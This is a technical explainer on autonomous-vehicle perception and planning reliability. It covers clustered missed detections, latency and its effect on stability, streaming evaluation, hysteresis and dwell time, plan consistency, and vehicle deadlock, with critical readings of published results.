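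Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, later replaced the invented errors with measured ones. They ran Apollo's perception software on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They then fitted Markov chains for different zones around the car and four levels of visibility. As expected, Apollo generally detected objects more often when they were more visible.

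In 500 simulated runs with a jaywalking pedestrian, the camera-only version came within a metre of her 99.2 percent of the time, while the lidar version never did. The camera version estimated her position so poorly that Apollo did not predict the collision. Missed detections do not explain the difference, because both versions detected her about equally often. The nuScenes labels come only twice a second, so chains fitted to them cannot represent streaks much shorter than half a second.

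### From missed frames to crash rates

Other researchers have tried to calculate how often missed detections would cause crashes. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, use a simple product (MTBF stands for "mean time between failures"):

crash rate = rate of perception errors × probability of a situation in which an error causes a crash

This is valid only if errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Heavy spray on a motorway could break that assumption, since it may make braking more urgent and detection harder.

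For motorway driving, the researchers used 150 hours of drone recordings from Germany to estimate the probability of a dangerous situation at about 20 percent. To get an error rate, they ran PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, on 1.4 hours of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. They found three misses, lasting 17 frames in total, that could have caused a severe crash. They counted every frame as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour and a severe crash about every 0.4 hours. Human drivers on German motorways average about 130,000 hours between such crashes.

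Oboril and colleagues present this only as an illustration. PointPillars is an academic detector that finds about 90 percent of objects, and they assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still while the car drove at the speed limit. The result also depends heavily on how they counted errors. The three misses lasted 5.7 frames on average, or about 1.1 seconds. Counting each miss as one error, instead of counting all 17 frames, would lower the error rate to 2.1 an hour and lengthen the time between crashes to about 2.4 hours (arithmetic).

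The researchers acknowledge that their error rate ignores how long each miss lasts. In a recording of 1,000 frames, a single miss of 500 frames gives the same error rate, 0.5, as 100 misses of five frames each, although the consequences would be very different. The researchers planned to include duration in a later version.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that moves randomly between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving fast and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The car either detects a hazard immediately or overlooks it for a random time. That time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that the car notices the hazard in the next moment does not depend on how long it has already overlooked it. For fast driving between intersections,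 this time averages 0.8 seconds (calculated from the published rate).

For an otherwise perfect car that initially overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.001. For a car that overlooks one in 10,000, the probability was about ten times lower. Popov and colleagues also report that the length of the delay had little or no effect on safety.

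That seems to contradict the simulations with Apollo, but the model's assumptions largely explain the difference. In most of the experiments, an accident can happen only after the car has detected the hazard, and its likelihood does not depend on how late the detection was. One group of experiments allows accidents during the delay, at a rate of 0.00001. If this rate is hourly, like others in the model, the chance of an accident during an average delay of 0.8 seconds is about two in a billion. Even a delay of eight seconds would barely matter in the model, though a real car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 160 metres in that time. The model therefore offers little evidence about the danger of long miss streaks.

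### How long real streaks last

Published measurements of streak lengths seem to be scarce, even from 2025 and 2026. The average of 5.7 frames from the Lyft recordings rests on only three events, but it suggests strong clustering. If the 17 missed frames were scattered at random over all 25,200 frames, the chance of any two being adjacent would be about 1 percent. Part of this clustering may come from the traffic, because a miss counts as severe only while another vehicle is close enough to hit.

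Taherin and colleagues report that short interruptions are common. With the three detectors they tested, at least one confirmed object had no matching box in 56 to 61 percent of the frames in which a detector ran. This figure gives little information about how long the interruptions lasted. If ten tracked objects were in view and each was missed independently 8 percent of the time, at least one would go unmatched in 57 percent of frames (1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57). Some of the unmatched objects may also have been hidden, or their predicted boxes may have been in the wrong place.

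*Following the Flow* (2026) measures streaks directly for small objects seen by event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images. For each object, it gives the longest run of missed detections as a fraction of the time the object was present. This makes detectors easy to compare, but a driving engineer would also need the length in seconds, since a streak of 10 percent might last a tenth of a second or several seconds.

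*TRIM* (2026) provides indirect evidence that the conditions behind a miss persist over time. It monitors a lidar detector's internal activity for signs that the detector has missed an object, and on nuScenes it worked better when it monitored several frames instead of one. However, combining frames might also help simply by averaging out noise.

A development team can check its detector by comparing how often it misses an object it missed in the previous frame with its overall miss rate. If the two rates are about equal, there is no sign that misses cluster in neighbouring frames. The team needs recordings with labels in every frame, and should make the comparison separately for near and distant objects. Otherwise, misses could look clustered because the detector often misses distant pedestrians, even if misses were independent at any given distance.

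### When misses are independent

Assuming that misses are independent is fair when their cause changes from one frame to the next. For example, random sensor noise may push a borderline confidence score above the threshold in one frame and below it in the next. The assumption is also reasonable for frames that have little in common, such as single images of different people taken on different days.

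Consecutive frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, and Motro and Ghosh argue that a detector will tend to make the same errors on very similar inputs. Whatever caused the first miss is often still there in the next frame.

How long a streak of missed detections lasts depends on its cause. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, the detector may find her again once she or the car has moved a few metres. Coasting can help here if the tracker had a good estimate of her speed before she disappeared. Glare from a low sun may last until the road bends. If a person looks unusual, for example because of a bulky costume, the detector may miss them for the entire encounter.

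In an extreme case, a detector might find the same nine of ten pedestrians in every frame and never find the tenth. Its overall miss rate would still be 10 percent, but the chance of missing a randomly chosen pedestrian in five given frames would be 0.1, or 10,000 times higher than if misses were independent. No deletion limit would help the tenth pedestrian, because the tracker would never start a track for her.

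Safety arguments need to account for these shared causes. *The missing link* (2021) provides a template for such an argument. The template defines hazards as sequences of errors. For example, repeated errors in the position of an oncoming vehicle can lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn. Because the detector works on single frames, the template needs a formula that links the probability of a single error to the probability of the sequence. This formula can differ between operating conditions, because rain, for instance, may cause several errors in a row.

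Shared causes also affect how much a test proves. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how confident an assessor can be in a system's reliability when the test results may depend on one another. In its example of autonomous vehicle safety, that confidence depends strongly on both the total number of failures and how many of them were consecutive.

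## Outputs that arrive late

A detector can find every pedestrian in every frame and still contribute to a collision if its results arrive too late. The car and the people around it keep moving while the software processes a frame, so a bounding box that was correct for that frame may be wrong by the time the car acts on it. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds and 7.5 metres in 500 milliseconds.

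The software can correct for the car's own movement fairly well, because sensors measure its speed and turning. But it has no measurement of what a pedestrian did after the last frame. If she walks at 1.5 metres per second, she moves 0.75 metres in half a second, which can take her from the kerb into the car's path.

Latency also leaves less distance for braking. With the same braking as in the earlier example, half a second of latency would make the car stop 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian instead of 10.

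### A latency budget

Every stage between the camera and the brakes adds latency. Engineers can set a limit for the total and assign each stage a share of it. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Stage | What takes time | Latency | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Exposing the image and sending it to the computer | 20 ms | 0.3 m |
| Inference | Running the detector's neural network | 60 ms | 0.9 m |
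| Tracking | Matching boxes to tracks and predicting paths | 20 ms | 0.3 m |
| Planning | Choosing a manoeuvre and a path | 50 ms | 0.75 m |
| Actuation | Building up brake pressure or turning the wheels | 150 ms | 2.25 m |
| Total | | 300 ms | 4.5 m |

If a pedestrian appears just after one frame, the software cannot detect them until the next frame, which adds a delay of up to 100 milliseconds at ten frames a second.

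Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *PLM-Net*, divide the total delay more simply, into the time the software needs to choose an action and the time the car needs to carry it out. They cite earlier research that puts the time to carry out a steering action at a fixed 200 milliseconds.

The largest source of delay differs between systems. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a simulated car whose steering takes 0.4 seconds to move from straight ahead to full lock. Their driving software, DIVA, completes a cycle in about 21 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, of which perception takes about 16. A faster processor would do little to speed up that car's response to a large steering command. In *SWIFT*, by contrast, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a large video model that takes 941.5 milliseconds to process new images from six cameras.

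### Constant delay, varying delay and slow updates

With a constant delay, every output is equally old when it arrives, so the software can compensate. If the delay is always 200 milliseconds, it can predict 200 milliseconds ahead.

A varying delay makes it harder to know how far ahead to predict, and it can also distort speed estimates. Suppose a tracker assumes frames are 0.1 seconds apart, but processing delays stretch one interval to 0.15 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 22.5 centimetres in that time, so the tracker calculates 2.25 metres per second. Recording the time of each frame avoids this error.

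A low update rate is a separate problem, because the system must use each output until the next one arrives. If outputs are 100 milliseconds old on arrival and come five times a second, their age rises from 100 to 300 milliseconds before each replacement. Adding processors can raise the update rate by allowing several frames to be processed at once, but each frame still takes just as long.

SWIFT's video model runs on one processor and updates its summary of the scene once a second. A much smaller planner on a second processor makes ten decisions a second, using this summary and the current camera images. The summary is between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old when the planner uses it, while a decision takes about 110 milliseconds.

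### Why delay can make steering unstable

Delay can do more than postpone a correction. In a closed loop, it can turn corrections into new errors.

Suppose a car has been driving 1 metre to the left of its lane centre. At each step, the steering corrects the car's position by half the latest measured offset. If the measurements are current, the offset halves at each step. If they are three steps old, the car keeps moving right after it has reached the centre, because the measurements still show it on the left. It swings 1.25 metres to the right, then 1.5 metres to the left, and the swings keep growing. If the measurements are only two steps old, the car still swings 0.75 metres to the right, but the later swings die out.

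Control engineers can calculate how much delay a loop tolerates. They look at how the loop responds to swings of different frequencies, and two quantities matter:

- The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the loop's correction is exactly as large as the error.
- The phase margin is the extra lag, measured as part of a cycle, that the loop can take at this frequency before its corrections sustain the swing instead of reducing it.

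A delay produces more lag at higher frequencies, because it takes up a larger part of a shorter cycle. The longest delay the loop can tolerate is therefore

delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

with the phase margin in radians and the frequency in radians per second. For a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second, the delay margin is 0.785 / 2 = 0.39 seconds. A controller that reacts faster, with a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and the same phase margin, tolerates only 0.20 seconds. Making the steering more responsive can therefore make it more sensitive to late perception.

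The delay margin covers only delay that the engineer did not already include when calculating the phase margin. It also assumes a constant delay and a controller whose corrections are proportional to the error. If the delay varies, the system can be unstable even if the delay always stays below the margin. Holding a command between updates also uses up some of the margin, because it acts roughly like an extra delay of half the update interval.

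Khalil and Kwon describe this kind of swinging in a lane-keeping system. On a straight road, the car drives normally despite the delay because the correct steering angle hardly changes. At the first curve it turns too late, and then it zigzags even after the road straightens. In their simulations at about 60 km/h, a car steered by a neural network left its lane, and then the track, at delays beyond roughly 0.30 to 0.35 seconds.

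### Scoring outputs against the present

An ordinary detection test compares each output with the frame that produced it, however long the detector took. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, introduced a test that includes the delay. Each time a new frame arrives, the test takes the latest finished output and compares it with the objects' true positions at that moment:

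streaming score = score over all pairs (true state at time *t*, latest output finished before time *t*)

The same formula works with any score designed for single frames.

Suppose frames arrive every 33 milliseconds and a detector needs 90 milliseconds for each frame it processes. It starts with the frame at time 0, finishes at 90 milliseconds, and moves on to the most recent frame, which arrived at 67. It finishes that one at about 180. When the test checks the output at 200 milliseconds, the boxes show where objects were 133 milliseconds earlier. The test counts them as errors if the objects have moved far enough since then.

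Li and colleagues applied this to street video from two US cities, with every frame labelled at 30 frames a second. Average precision fell from 38.0 to 6.2 out of 100 when they switched from the ordinary test to the streaming test. Tracking, forecasting and better scheduling raised it to 17.8. In a simulation with unlimited graphics processors, it rose only to 20.3, because extra processors do not shorten the time each frame takes.

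Better scheduling sometimes means leaving the processor idle. In the example above, the detector is free at 90 milliseconds, but the latest frame is already 23 milliseconds old. If it starts at once, the result will be 113 milliseconds old when the detector finishes. If it waits 10 milliseconds for the next frame, the result will be 90 milliseconds old.

The best detector for a streaming test therefore balances speed and accuracy, and is neither the fastest nor the most accurate. The score is still an imperfect guide to safety, because it weights a parked car the same as a pedestrian in the road and comes from an open-loop test, where a late output never changes the next frame.

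*Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to detectors that estimate 3D positions from several cameras. An earlier 3D test covered only detectors that use one frame at a time. The newer test also covers detectors that use past frames, and it allows the latency to vary at random.

These detectors can lose accuracy because their outputs are late and because past frames come at irregular intervals, although the detectors learned from evenly spaced ones. An output is one processing period old when it appears and remains the latest for another period, so it can become twice as old as the processing time. With frames half a second apart, Peng and colleagues found a 14.8% drop in mean average precision.

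Slower hardware can change which detector is better. On a fast graphics card, the detector BEVFormer scored 0.310 in the streaming test and BEVDet scored 0.289. On an older card, BEVFormer processed only 0.3 frames a second and its score fell to 0.074, while BEVDet processed 3.3 frames a second and still scored 0.254. A development team that compares detectors on its office computers could therefore choose the wrong one for the car.

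### Simulated driving with delayed commands

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 routes in a driving simulator. Its driving score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations. Under the standard rules, the simulator waits while the driving software makes each decision, so slow decisions don't lower the score. One system in Wang, Yang and colleagues' comparison scored 79.31 although it needs 2.5 seconds per decision.

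In a test of the effect of latency, the simulator kept running while SWIFT made each decision. The car kept its previous throttle, brake and steering commands until the new ones took effect. SWIFT drove all 220 routes three times at each delay.

| Delay | Decisions per second | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 10 | 80.30 | 56.36% |
| 100 ms | 10 | 75.62 | 52.12% |
| 500 ms | 2 | 50.24 | 16.67% |
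| 1,000 ms | 1 | 11.32 | 0.91% |

At a delay of one second, only 6 of 660 drives succeeded, compared with 372 without a delay.

The decision rate changed along with the delay, because the software began each new decision only after the previous command had taken effect. At 1,000 milliseconds, a command was based on one-second-old images when it took effect, and it stayed in effect for another second. Only the first two rows have the same decision rate, so only they isolate the effect of delay, which lowered the driving score by about 4.7 points. The much larger drops in the other rows combine the effects of delay and less frequent decisions. To separate the two, one run could make ten decisions a second and apply each after 500 milliseconds, and another could make two decisions a second and apply each immediately.

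Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that closed-loop driving requires a latency of about 100 milliseconds. Their evidence is weaker than they suggest, because they tested only one planner and no latencies between 100 and 500 milliseconds. They also kept the trained model fixed, and a planner trained with longer delays might have done better.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested infrequent updates more directly, on 52 Bench2Drive routes that are hard to steer or to drive at the right speed. They ran DIVA's perception less often and gave it a latency of 0.1 seconds. In one version, the car held each command until the next perception result arrived. In the other, a small control network issued a new command 20 times a second. The network used the last perception result along with the car's current speed and turning rate, and shifted the planned route to match the car's current position.

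When perception updated five times a second, driving performance collapsed in the version that held its commands between updates. With the fast control path, the driving score barely depended on the perception rate, and the car drifted only slightly further from its intended path. A conventional controller that ran 20 times a second on the shifted route also stayed close to its normal score, so the benefit seems to come mainly from correcting often for the car's own movement rather than from the learned control network.

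A fast control path has no new information about other road users. With a latency of 0.1 seconds and five updates a second, the controller could have no information about a pedestrian for up to 0.3 seconds after they step out. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres in that time. Only 4 of the 52 routes focused on emergency braking, so the test gives limited evidence about such cases.

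### The delay cost of confirmation

Developers often add delay on purpose to suppress flicker. A tracker's confirmation rule does this, and a stricter rule might make the planner wait for five consecutive detections. Uber's one-second action suppression served a similar purpose at the step just before braking.

At ten frames a second, the fifth frame comes 0.4 seconds after the first. The pedestrian may have appeared up to 0.1 seconds before the first frame, so under the rule the output can come half a second after the pedestrian appears. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in that time.

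In return, the rule can remove nearly all brief false alarms. Suppose the detector reports a nonexistent object at some spot in 5 percent of frames, independently in each frame. The planner would react to a false alarm about every two seconds without the rule, and about once every 94 hours with it. The rule removes far fewer persistent false alarms.

Misses lengthen the wait, as they do under a tracker's three-hit rule, so the delay is longest when the detector is already performing poorly. If misses are independent, five hits in a row take an average of 6.9 frames for a detector that finds the pedestrian in 90 percent of frames, and 16.5 frames, or more than a second and a half, for one that finds her in 70 percent.

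A more lenient rule requires three hits within five frames. It can confirm a pedestrian at the third frame and tolerates some misses, but in the example above, about 0.1 percent of five-frame windows would contain enough false alarms to pass. The car could also match its response to the evidence by no longer accelerating after the first report, braking gently after the second or third, and braking hard only after the fifth. A false alarm would then slow the car slightly instead of causing an emergency stop, though repeated slowing might still confuse a following driver.

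Smoothing an object's position also introduces a delay. Suppose each new estimate consists of 20 percent of the latest measurement and 80 percent of the previous estimate. This reduces jitter, but the estimate for an object moving at a steady speed lags four frames behind. At ten frames a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second would appear 0.6 metres behind her true position. A Kalman filter can largely avoid this lag while she walks steadily, because it also estimates her speed, but it still needs a few frames to respond when she turns or stops. Hysteresis can similarly delay a planner's choice of manoeuvre.

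### Latency that grows in busy scenes

Some stages take longer when there are more objects. A tracker that compares every track with every new box makes 100 comparisons for 10 objects and 2,500 for 50. The predictor also calculates more paths, and the planner checks more of them for collisions.

Latency can be highest near a crowded crossing, where a late response is also most dangerous. Suppose a system takes 80 milliseconds for 90 percent of its frames and 300 milliseconds for the busiest 10 percent. The average is 102 milliseconds, but near the crowd a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres before it responds. A latency test should report the slowest frames for each kind of scene, not just the average over a whole drive.

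Not every stage slows down in this way. A neural network that performs the same calculations on every image takes about the same time for an empty road as for a crowd. SWIFT's decision times, for instance, had a standard deviation of only 2.9 milliseconds over 200 measurements on a dedicated processor. Times can still vary if several programs share a processor. Khalil and Kwon, citing earlier research, attribute uneven delays to computationally intensive image processing that takes longer in some driving situations than in others.

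Developers can limit the problem by giving each stage a deadline. A planner might process the nearest objects first and use older predictions for the rest if it runs out of time. This keeps latency predictable, but the planner has to rank the objects correctly, because a distant cyclist approaching quickly may matter more than a nearby pedestrian who is walking away.

### Compensating by forecasting

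If the software knows how old its information is, it can estimate the present situation instead of treating the old one as current. The simplest method moves each object forward at its last estimated speed, as a coasting tracker does. Khalil and Kwon's PLM-Net instead forecasts the car's own steering.

It leaves the existing steering network unchanged and adds a second network that predicts, from each camera image, the steering angles that would be right 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 seconds later. The program measures the current delay and interpolates between the two nearest predictions. For example, if the prediction is 0.10 for a delay of 0.20 seconds and 0.15 for 0.25 seconds, the program uses 0.12 for a delay of 0.22 seconds. The extra computation adds about 3.6 milliseconds per frame.

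Khalil and Kwon tested this on a simulated track at about 60 km/h and compared the steering with that of the same car without a delay. With a constant delay of 0.2 seconds, the average difference was 0.19 without compensation and 0.07 with it, a reduction of 62 percent. A value of 1 on their scale is a 450-degree turn of the steering wheel, so these differences are about 86 and 33 degrees. When the delay varied between 0 and 0.35 seconds, compensation reduced the difference by almost 79 percent.

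Most measures of the car's path also improved, but one got worse. At the constant delay, the area between the car's path and the lane centre over the whole track rose from about 23,000 without compensation to 39,500 with it. For the car without a delay, the area was 4,700. Khalil and Kwon describe this measure as improved, contrary to their own results.

The test was also narrow, because the car drove at a fixed speed with no traffic and PLM-Net controlled only the steering. The simulator gave the program the exact delay, whereas a real car would have to measure it by comparing time stamps from several components. If that measurement were wrong by 0.1 seconds, the program would choose the steering for a point on the road 1.7 metres from the correct one.

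Forecasting is easier for lane keeping, because an old image already shows the road ahead. Pedestrians are harder to forecast because they can stop or turn at any time. If a pedestrian stops just after the last frame, a half-second forecast based on a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second puts her 0.75 metres too far ahead. Forecasting also needs an accurate speed, so it works poorly just after a tracker has lost an object's history, as in Tempe. A forecast of existing tracks cannot include a child who runs out from behind a parked van after the last frame.

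SWIFT shows how forecasts and fresh observations can work together. Its video model learns from sequences that extend two seconds into the future, which covers the 1.94 seconds that a summary may have to stay in use. In an open-loop test with summaries 1.5 seconds old, a version trained to look only one second ahead scored 89.2 out of 100, compared with 90.9 for the two-second version.

Even with this preparation, the planner relied on current images. When Wang, Yang and colleagues removed them from the planner's input in the closed-loop test, the driving score fell by 10.8 points and the success rate in emergency-braking scenarios fell from 88 to 62 percent. They did not retrain the planner to drive without current images, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. But in the open-loop test, removing the images lowered the score by only 0.1 points when the summary was fresh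 and by 5.6 points when it was two seconds old, which suggests that most of the drop came from outdated information.

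## Planners that change their minds and vehicles that loop

Accurate and timely perception does not guarantee a steady plan. Many planners replan several times a second. When two options are almost equally good, small errors in the input can decide which one the planner picks, and the car may alternate between them. Engineers call this decision oscillation. The car can run out of safe plans even if every plan in the series was safe on its own.

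Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a fallen branch appears 40 metres ahead. The car can avoid it equally well by moving 2 metres to the left or right. With a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, this takes 1.4 seconds, or 21 metres of road, so either side works if the planner sticks to it. If the planner alternates between them, the steering commands roughly cancel out and the car carries straight on. After 1.25 seconds, it is too late to steer around the branch at that acceleration. For another 0.4 seconds, the car can still start braking at 7.5 metres per second squared and stop in time. After that, it has to brake even harder to avoid the branch.

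In Tempe, Uber's plan to steer around the woman also became impossible within 0.3 seconds, but there the reason was that she kept walking.

### Hysteresis between two equal options

This example uses invented values. A planner compares two manoeuvres ten times a second and picks the one with the lower cost. Their true costs are equal, but perception errors add random noise with a standard deviation of *s* to each cost, independently for each manoeuvre and each cycle. Each manoeuvre therefore has the lower cost half the time, whatever the planner chose before, so the planner switches in half of its cycles on average, or five times a second.

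Hysteresis is a rule that a new option must beat the current one by a set margin before the planner switches. Let the margin be 3*s*. The difference between the two noisy costs has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, or about 1.41*s*, so the chance of a switch in any one cycle is

P(*Z* > 3 / 1.41) = P(*Z* > 2.12) = 0.017

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. At ten cycles a second, the planner now switches about once every six seconds.

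The margin also makes the planner slower to respond to real changes. If the other manoeuvre becomes better by less than the margin, the planner keeps the worse one until noise happens to push the difference past the margin. Without noise, it would keep the worse one indefinitely.

| Margin | Average time between switches when the costs are equal | Average wait for a switch after the other option becomes cheaper by *s* |
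|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| *s* | 0.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 2*s* | 1.3 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 3*s* | 5.9 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 4*s* | 43 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

A margin also has to suit the noise. If rain doubles the noise, a margin set at three times the dry-weather noise lets the planner switch about every 0.7 seconds. Real perception errors tend to last several frames. If the noise stayed the same for a second at a time, a planner without a margin would switch only once every two seconds, but the car would follow each choice long enough to swerve noticeably.

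Developers can also set different margins depending on the direction of the switch. For example, a planner might need only a small advantage to start braking but a large one to stop braking. Another option is to average the costs over several cycles, which causes the same kind of delay as smoothing an object's position.

### Minimum dwell time

Another remedy is a minimum dwell time, the time a system must stay in one mode before it may switch again. The idea comes from the theory of switched systems. Liberzon and Morse (1999), in *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems*, define such a system as a family of subsystems with a rule that controls the switching between them. An example would be a car with one steering controller for lane keeping and another for evasive manoeuvres.

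A switched system can be unstable even if every mode is stable on its own. Suppose a car has a sharp and a gentle steering mode, and each one brings it back to the lane centre in shrinking swings:

- From 1 metre left of the centre, the sharp mode brings the car back quickly, so it crosses the centre with a sideways speed of 2 metres per second. The sharp mode then stops it 0.8 metres to the right.
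- From the same starting point, the gentle mode brings the car across the centre at only 0.4 metres per second. It stops sideways movement more weakly, so the car again ends up 0.8 metres to the right.

Suppose the software uses the sharp mode whenever the car is returning to the centre and the gentle mode whenever it is moving away. The car crosses the centre at 2 metres per second, the gentle mode lets it run 4 metres to the right, and the next swing reaches 16 metres. If the car stayed in each mode for several swings before switching, the swings would shrink within each mode by more than the switches made them grow.

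Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, work this out in general. For each mode, they define an energy-like quantity *V* that measures how far the system is from its target. *V* shrinks at a steady rate while the system stays in the mode, and a switch can multiply it by no more than a fixed factor. For example, if *V* halves every second and a switch can at most quadruple it, then after *t* seconds and *N* switches

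*V* ≤ 4^*N* × (1/2)^*t* × starting value

The deviation therefore dies out if switches are more than two seconds apart on average. Two quick switches in a row do no lasting harm if a longer pause follows. Hespanha and Morse allow for this by limiting the number of switches in any period of length *t*:

number of switches ≤ *N*₀ + *t* / *τ*

Here *τ* is the average dwell time and *N*₀, the "chatter bound", allows for bursts of switching. With *τ* at 2.5 seconds and *N*₀ at 3, the system may switch up to seven times in ten seconds. They prove that for linear systems whose modes all settle at some minimum rate, a long enough average dwell time makes the switching stable, however large the chatter bound.

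A fixed dwell time can keep the system in a bad mode. Hespanha and Morse point out that in nonlinear systems, the deviation may grow without limit before the time is up. At 15 metres per second, a car that has to stay in an "overtake" mode for two seconds after an oncoming vehicle appears would travel 30 metres before it could switch modes.

They therefore also study hysteresis with a proportional margin, where a new controller takes over only if its error score is lower than the current one's by a set proportion. They prove that this keeps switching slow on average under bounded noise and disturbances. The proof relies on scores that add up past errors and let old ones fade gradually, so a score cannot jump from one moment to the next. The guarantee does not cover a planner that compares newly calculated costs in every cycle, as in the example above.

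Delayed information makes the requirements stricter. Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* considers systems in which both the feedback and the switching are delayed. It derives a stability condition that sets upper limits on the delays and a lower limit on the average dwell time.

### Consistency between successive plans

These theorems need equations for each mode, which are rarely available when the planner is a neural network. Researchers who work on such planners instead measure how much each plan differs from the one before.

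Much of this work concerns end-to-end planners, which learn perception and planning together in one network. Some propose several paths in each cycle and choose the highest-scoring one, so the choice can change from one cycle to the next when two scores are close. Wang, Li and colleagues, who developed DIVA, describe the output of end-to-end planners as inconsistent over time, with sudden jumps in speed. The controllers that carry out the plans assume a smooth path. According to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026), inconsistent paths can therefore destabilise the commands to the car.

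Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, developed a method called MomAD to make successive plans more alike. In each cycle, it does the following:

1. The network proposes 18 paths: six for turning left, six for going straight and six for turning right.
2. The program converts the new paths and the previous plan to the same coordinates, because the car has moved in the meantime.
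3. It looks for the new path closest to the previous plan. For each pair of paths, it finds the point on either path that is furthest from the other path, and uses that distance as the measure of difference (the Hausdorff distance).
4. The network combines its internal data for the closest path with stored data from the previous cycle. It then generates new paths and chooses the one with the highest score.

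Since the final choice depends on the score, MomAD can still abandon the previous plan.

Song, Jia and colleagues also introduced Trajectory Prediction Consistency (TPC), which measures the difference in metres between each plan and the previous one over the period that both cover. Lower values mean more consistent plans. On recorded drives from nuScenes, with plans reaching six seconds ahead, MomAD had a TPC of 1.61 metres, compared with 1.99 for SparseDrive, the planner it builds on. On 17 scenes with turns, MomAD had a TPC of 1.93 metres, compared with 2.90 for SparseDrive.

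The safety gains were smaller. In the turning scenes, the collision rate of the six-second plans fell from 2.57 to 2.31 percent. This is a reduction of about 10 percent (0.26 percentage points), not the 26 percent that Song, Jia and colleagues report. With three-second plans on the full nuScenes validation set, MomAD's average collision rate was slightly higher than SparseDrive's (0.09 versus 0.08 percent).

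In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive's 220 simulated routes, MomAD raised SparseDrive's success rate from 16.71 to 18.11 percent, or about three more routes, which could be due to chance. The smoothness score rose from 48.63 to 51.20. The paper's reported 16.3 percent improvement in success rate matches the relative change for another planner, VAD, which rose from 15.00 to 17.44 percent with MomAD. Part of that gain came from letting VAD propose several paths, which on its own raised the rate to 15.91 percent. All these planners failed on more than 80 percent of the routes, so inconsistent plans were probably not their main problem.

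A low TPC does not show that the plans are good. A planner whose plan was always to drive straight ahead at the same speed would score almost perfectly, even with a pedestrian in the road. If a child runs out, the plan ought to change, but that change raises TPC just as a flip caused by noise does.

In *MomADv2* (2026), Song, Zhang and colleagues argue that a stored plan can also mislead the network when the route instruction changes, for example from "straight" to "left". Their version reuses a stored plan only if it belongs to the same instruction and a continuous series of frames. It also gives less weight to older plans and to plans that differ more from the current one.

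They compared several ways of using memory on nuScenes recordings. The figures are average collision rates for plans reaching up to six seconds ahead.

| Use of earlier plans | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92% |
| Reused without checks | 1.01% |
| Same route instruction only | 0.89% |
| Same instruction and continuous frames | 0.83% |
| All checks and weights | 0.76% |

Reusing plans without checks was therefore worse than having no memory. On another benchmark, the planner did best with four stored plans and worse with six or eight.

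On Bench2Drive, MomADv2 succeeded on 24.24 percent of routes and MomAD on 18.11 percent, a difference of about 13 routes. But MomADv2 also has a new component that corrects the shape of the chosen path, and the closed-loop comparison does not separate its effect from that of the selective memory.

More recent work shows that better individual plans can be less consistent with one another. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a planner on many scored alternative paths instead of only the path a human driver took. In a test with 450 real scenes and 5,462 computer-generated continuations, the larger training set raised the planner's overall score from 50.80 to 56.13 and improved its collision scores. But its "extended comfort" score, which measures consistency between successive plans, fell from 70.6 to 32.3 in the continuations. The training scored each path separately, so it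 did not reward the planner for staying close to its previous plan.

MomADv2 had a similar result on the same benchmark, despite its purpose. It scored 39.5 overall, compared with 23.1 for TransFuser, an older planner, but its extended comfort score in the continuations was 53.3, compared with TransFuser's 75.9. On an easier set of scenes, MomADv2 scored better on both measures.

*ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports slightly better TPC values than MomAD on nuScenes, with 1.04 metres against 1.19 at four seconds and 1.60 against 1.61 at six seconds. These figures also come from open-loop tests.

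### Deadlock and livelock

Vehicles can also get stuck because of how they react to one another. In a deadlock, each vehicle waits for another to act, so none of them moves. This happens when four cars arrive at a four-way stop together and each gives way to the car on its right. In a livelock, the vehicles keep acting but make no progress. Two cars that meet in a narrow lane may both reverse to make room, then both drive forward and meet again. A single system can also keep repeating an action that doesn't help, as when a language-model agent retries the same failed step.

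Both problems often arise because the participants follow the same rule at the same time. Random waiting times or a fixed priority order can break the symmetry. A rule such as "after ten seconds without progress, try to pass" also ends a deadlock, but it may send a car into traffic the car should have waited for.

All of this happened at the 2007 Urban Challenge, a driverless-car race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Eleven driverless cars shared a closed course in Victorville, California, with human-driven cars on 3 November. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) lists seven collisions and close calls between the driverless cars.

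In one close call, MIT's car Talos gave way to another car, Odin, which then stopped as it entered the intersection. Talos's software calculated that a stationary car would never reach it, so Talos set off, and Odin set off too. Talos had to brake and turn hard to avoid Odin. Much the same happened later with a car called Ben.

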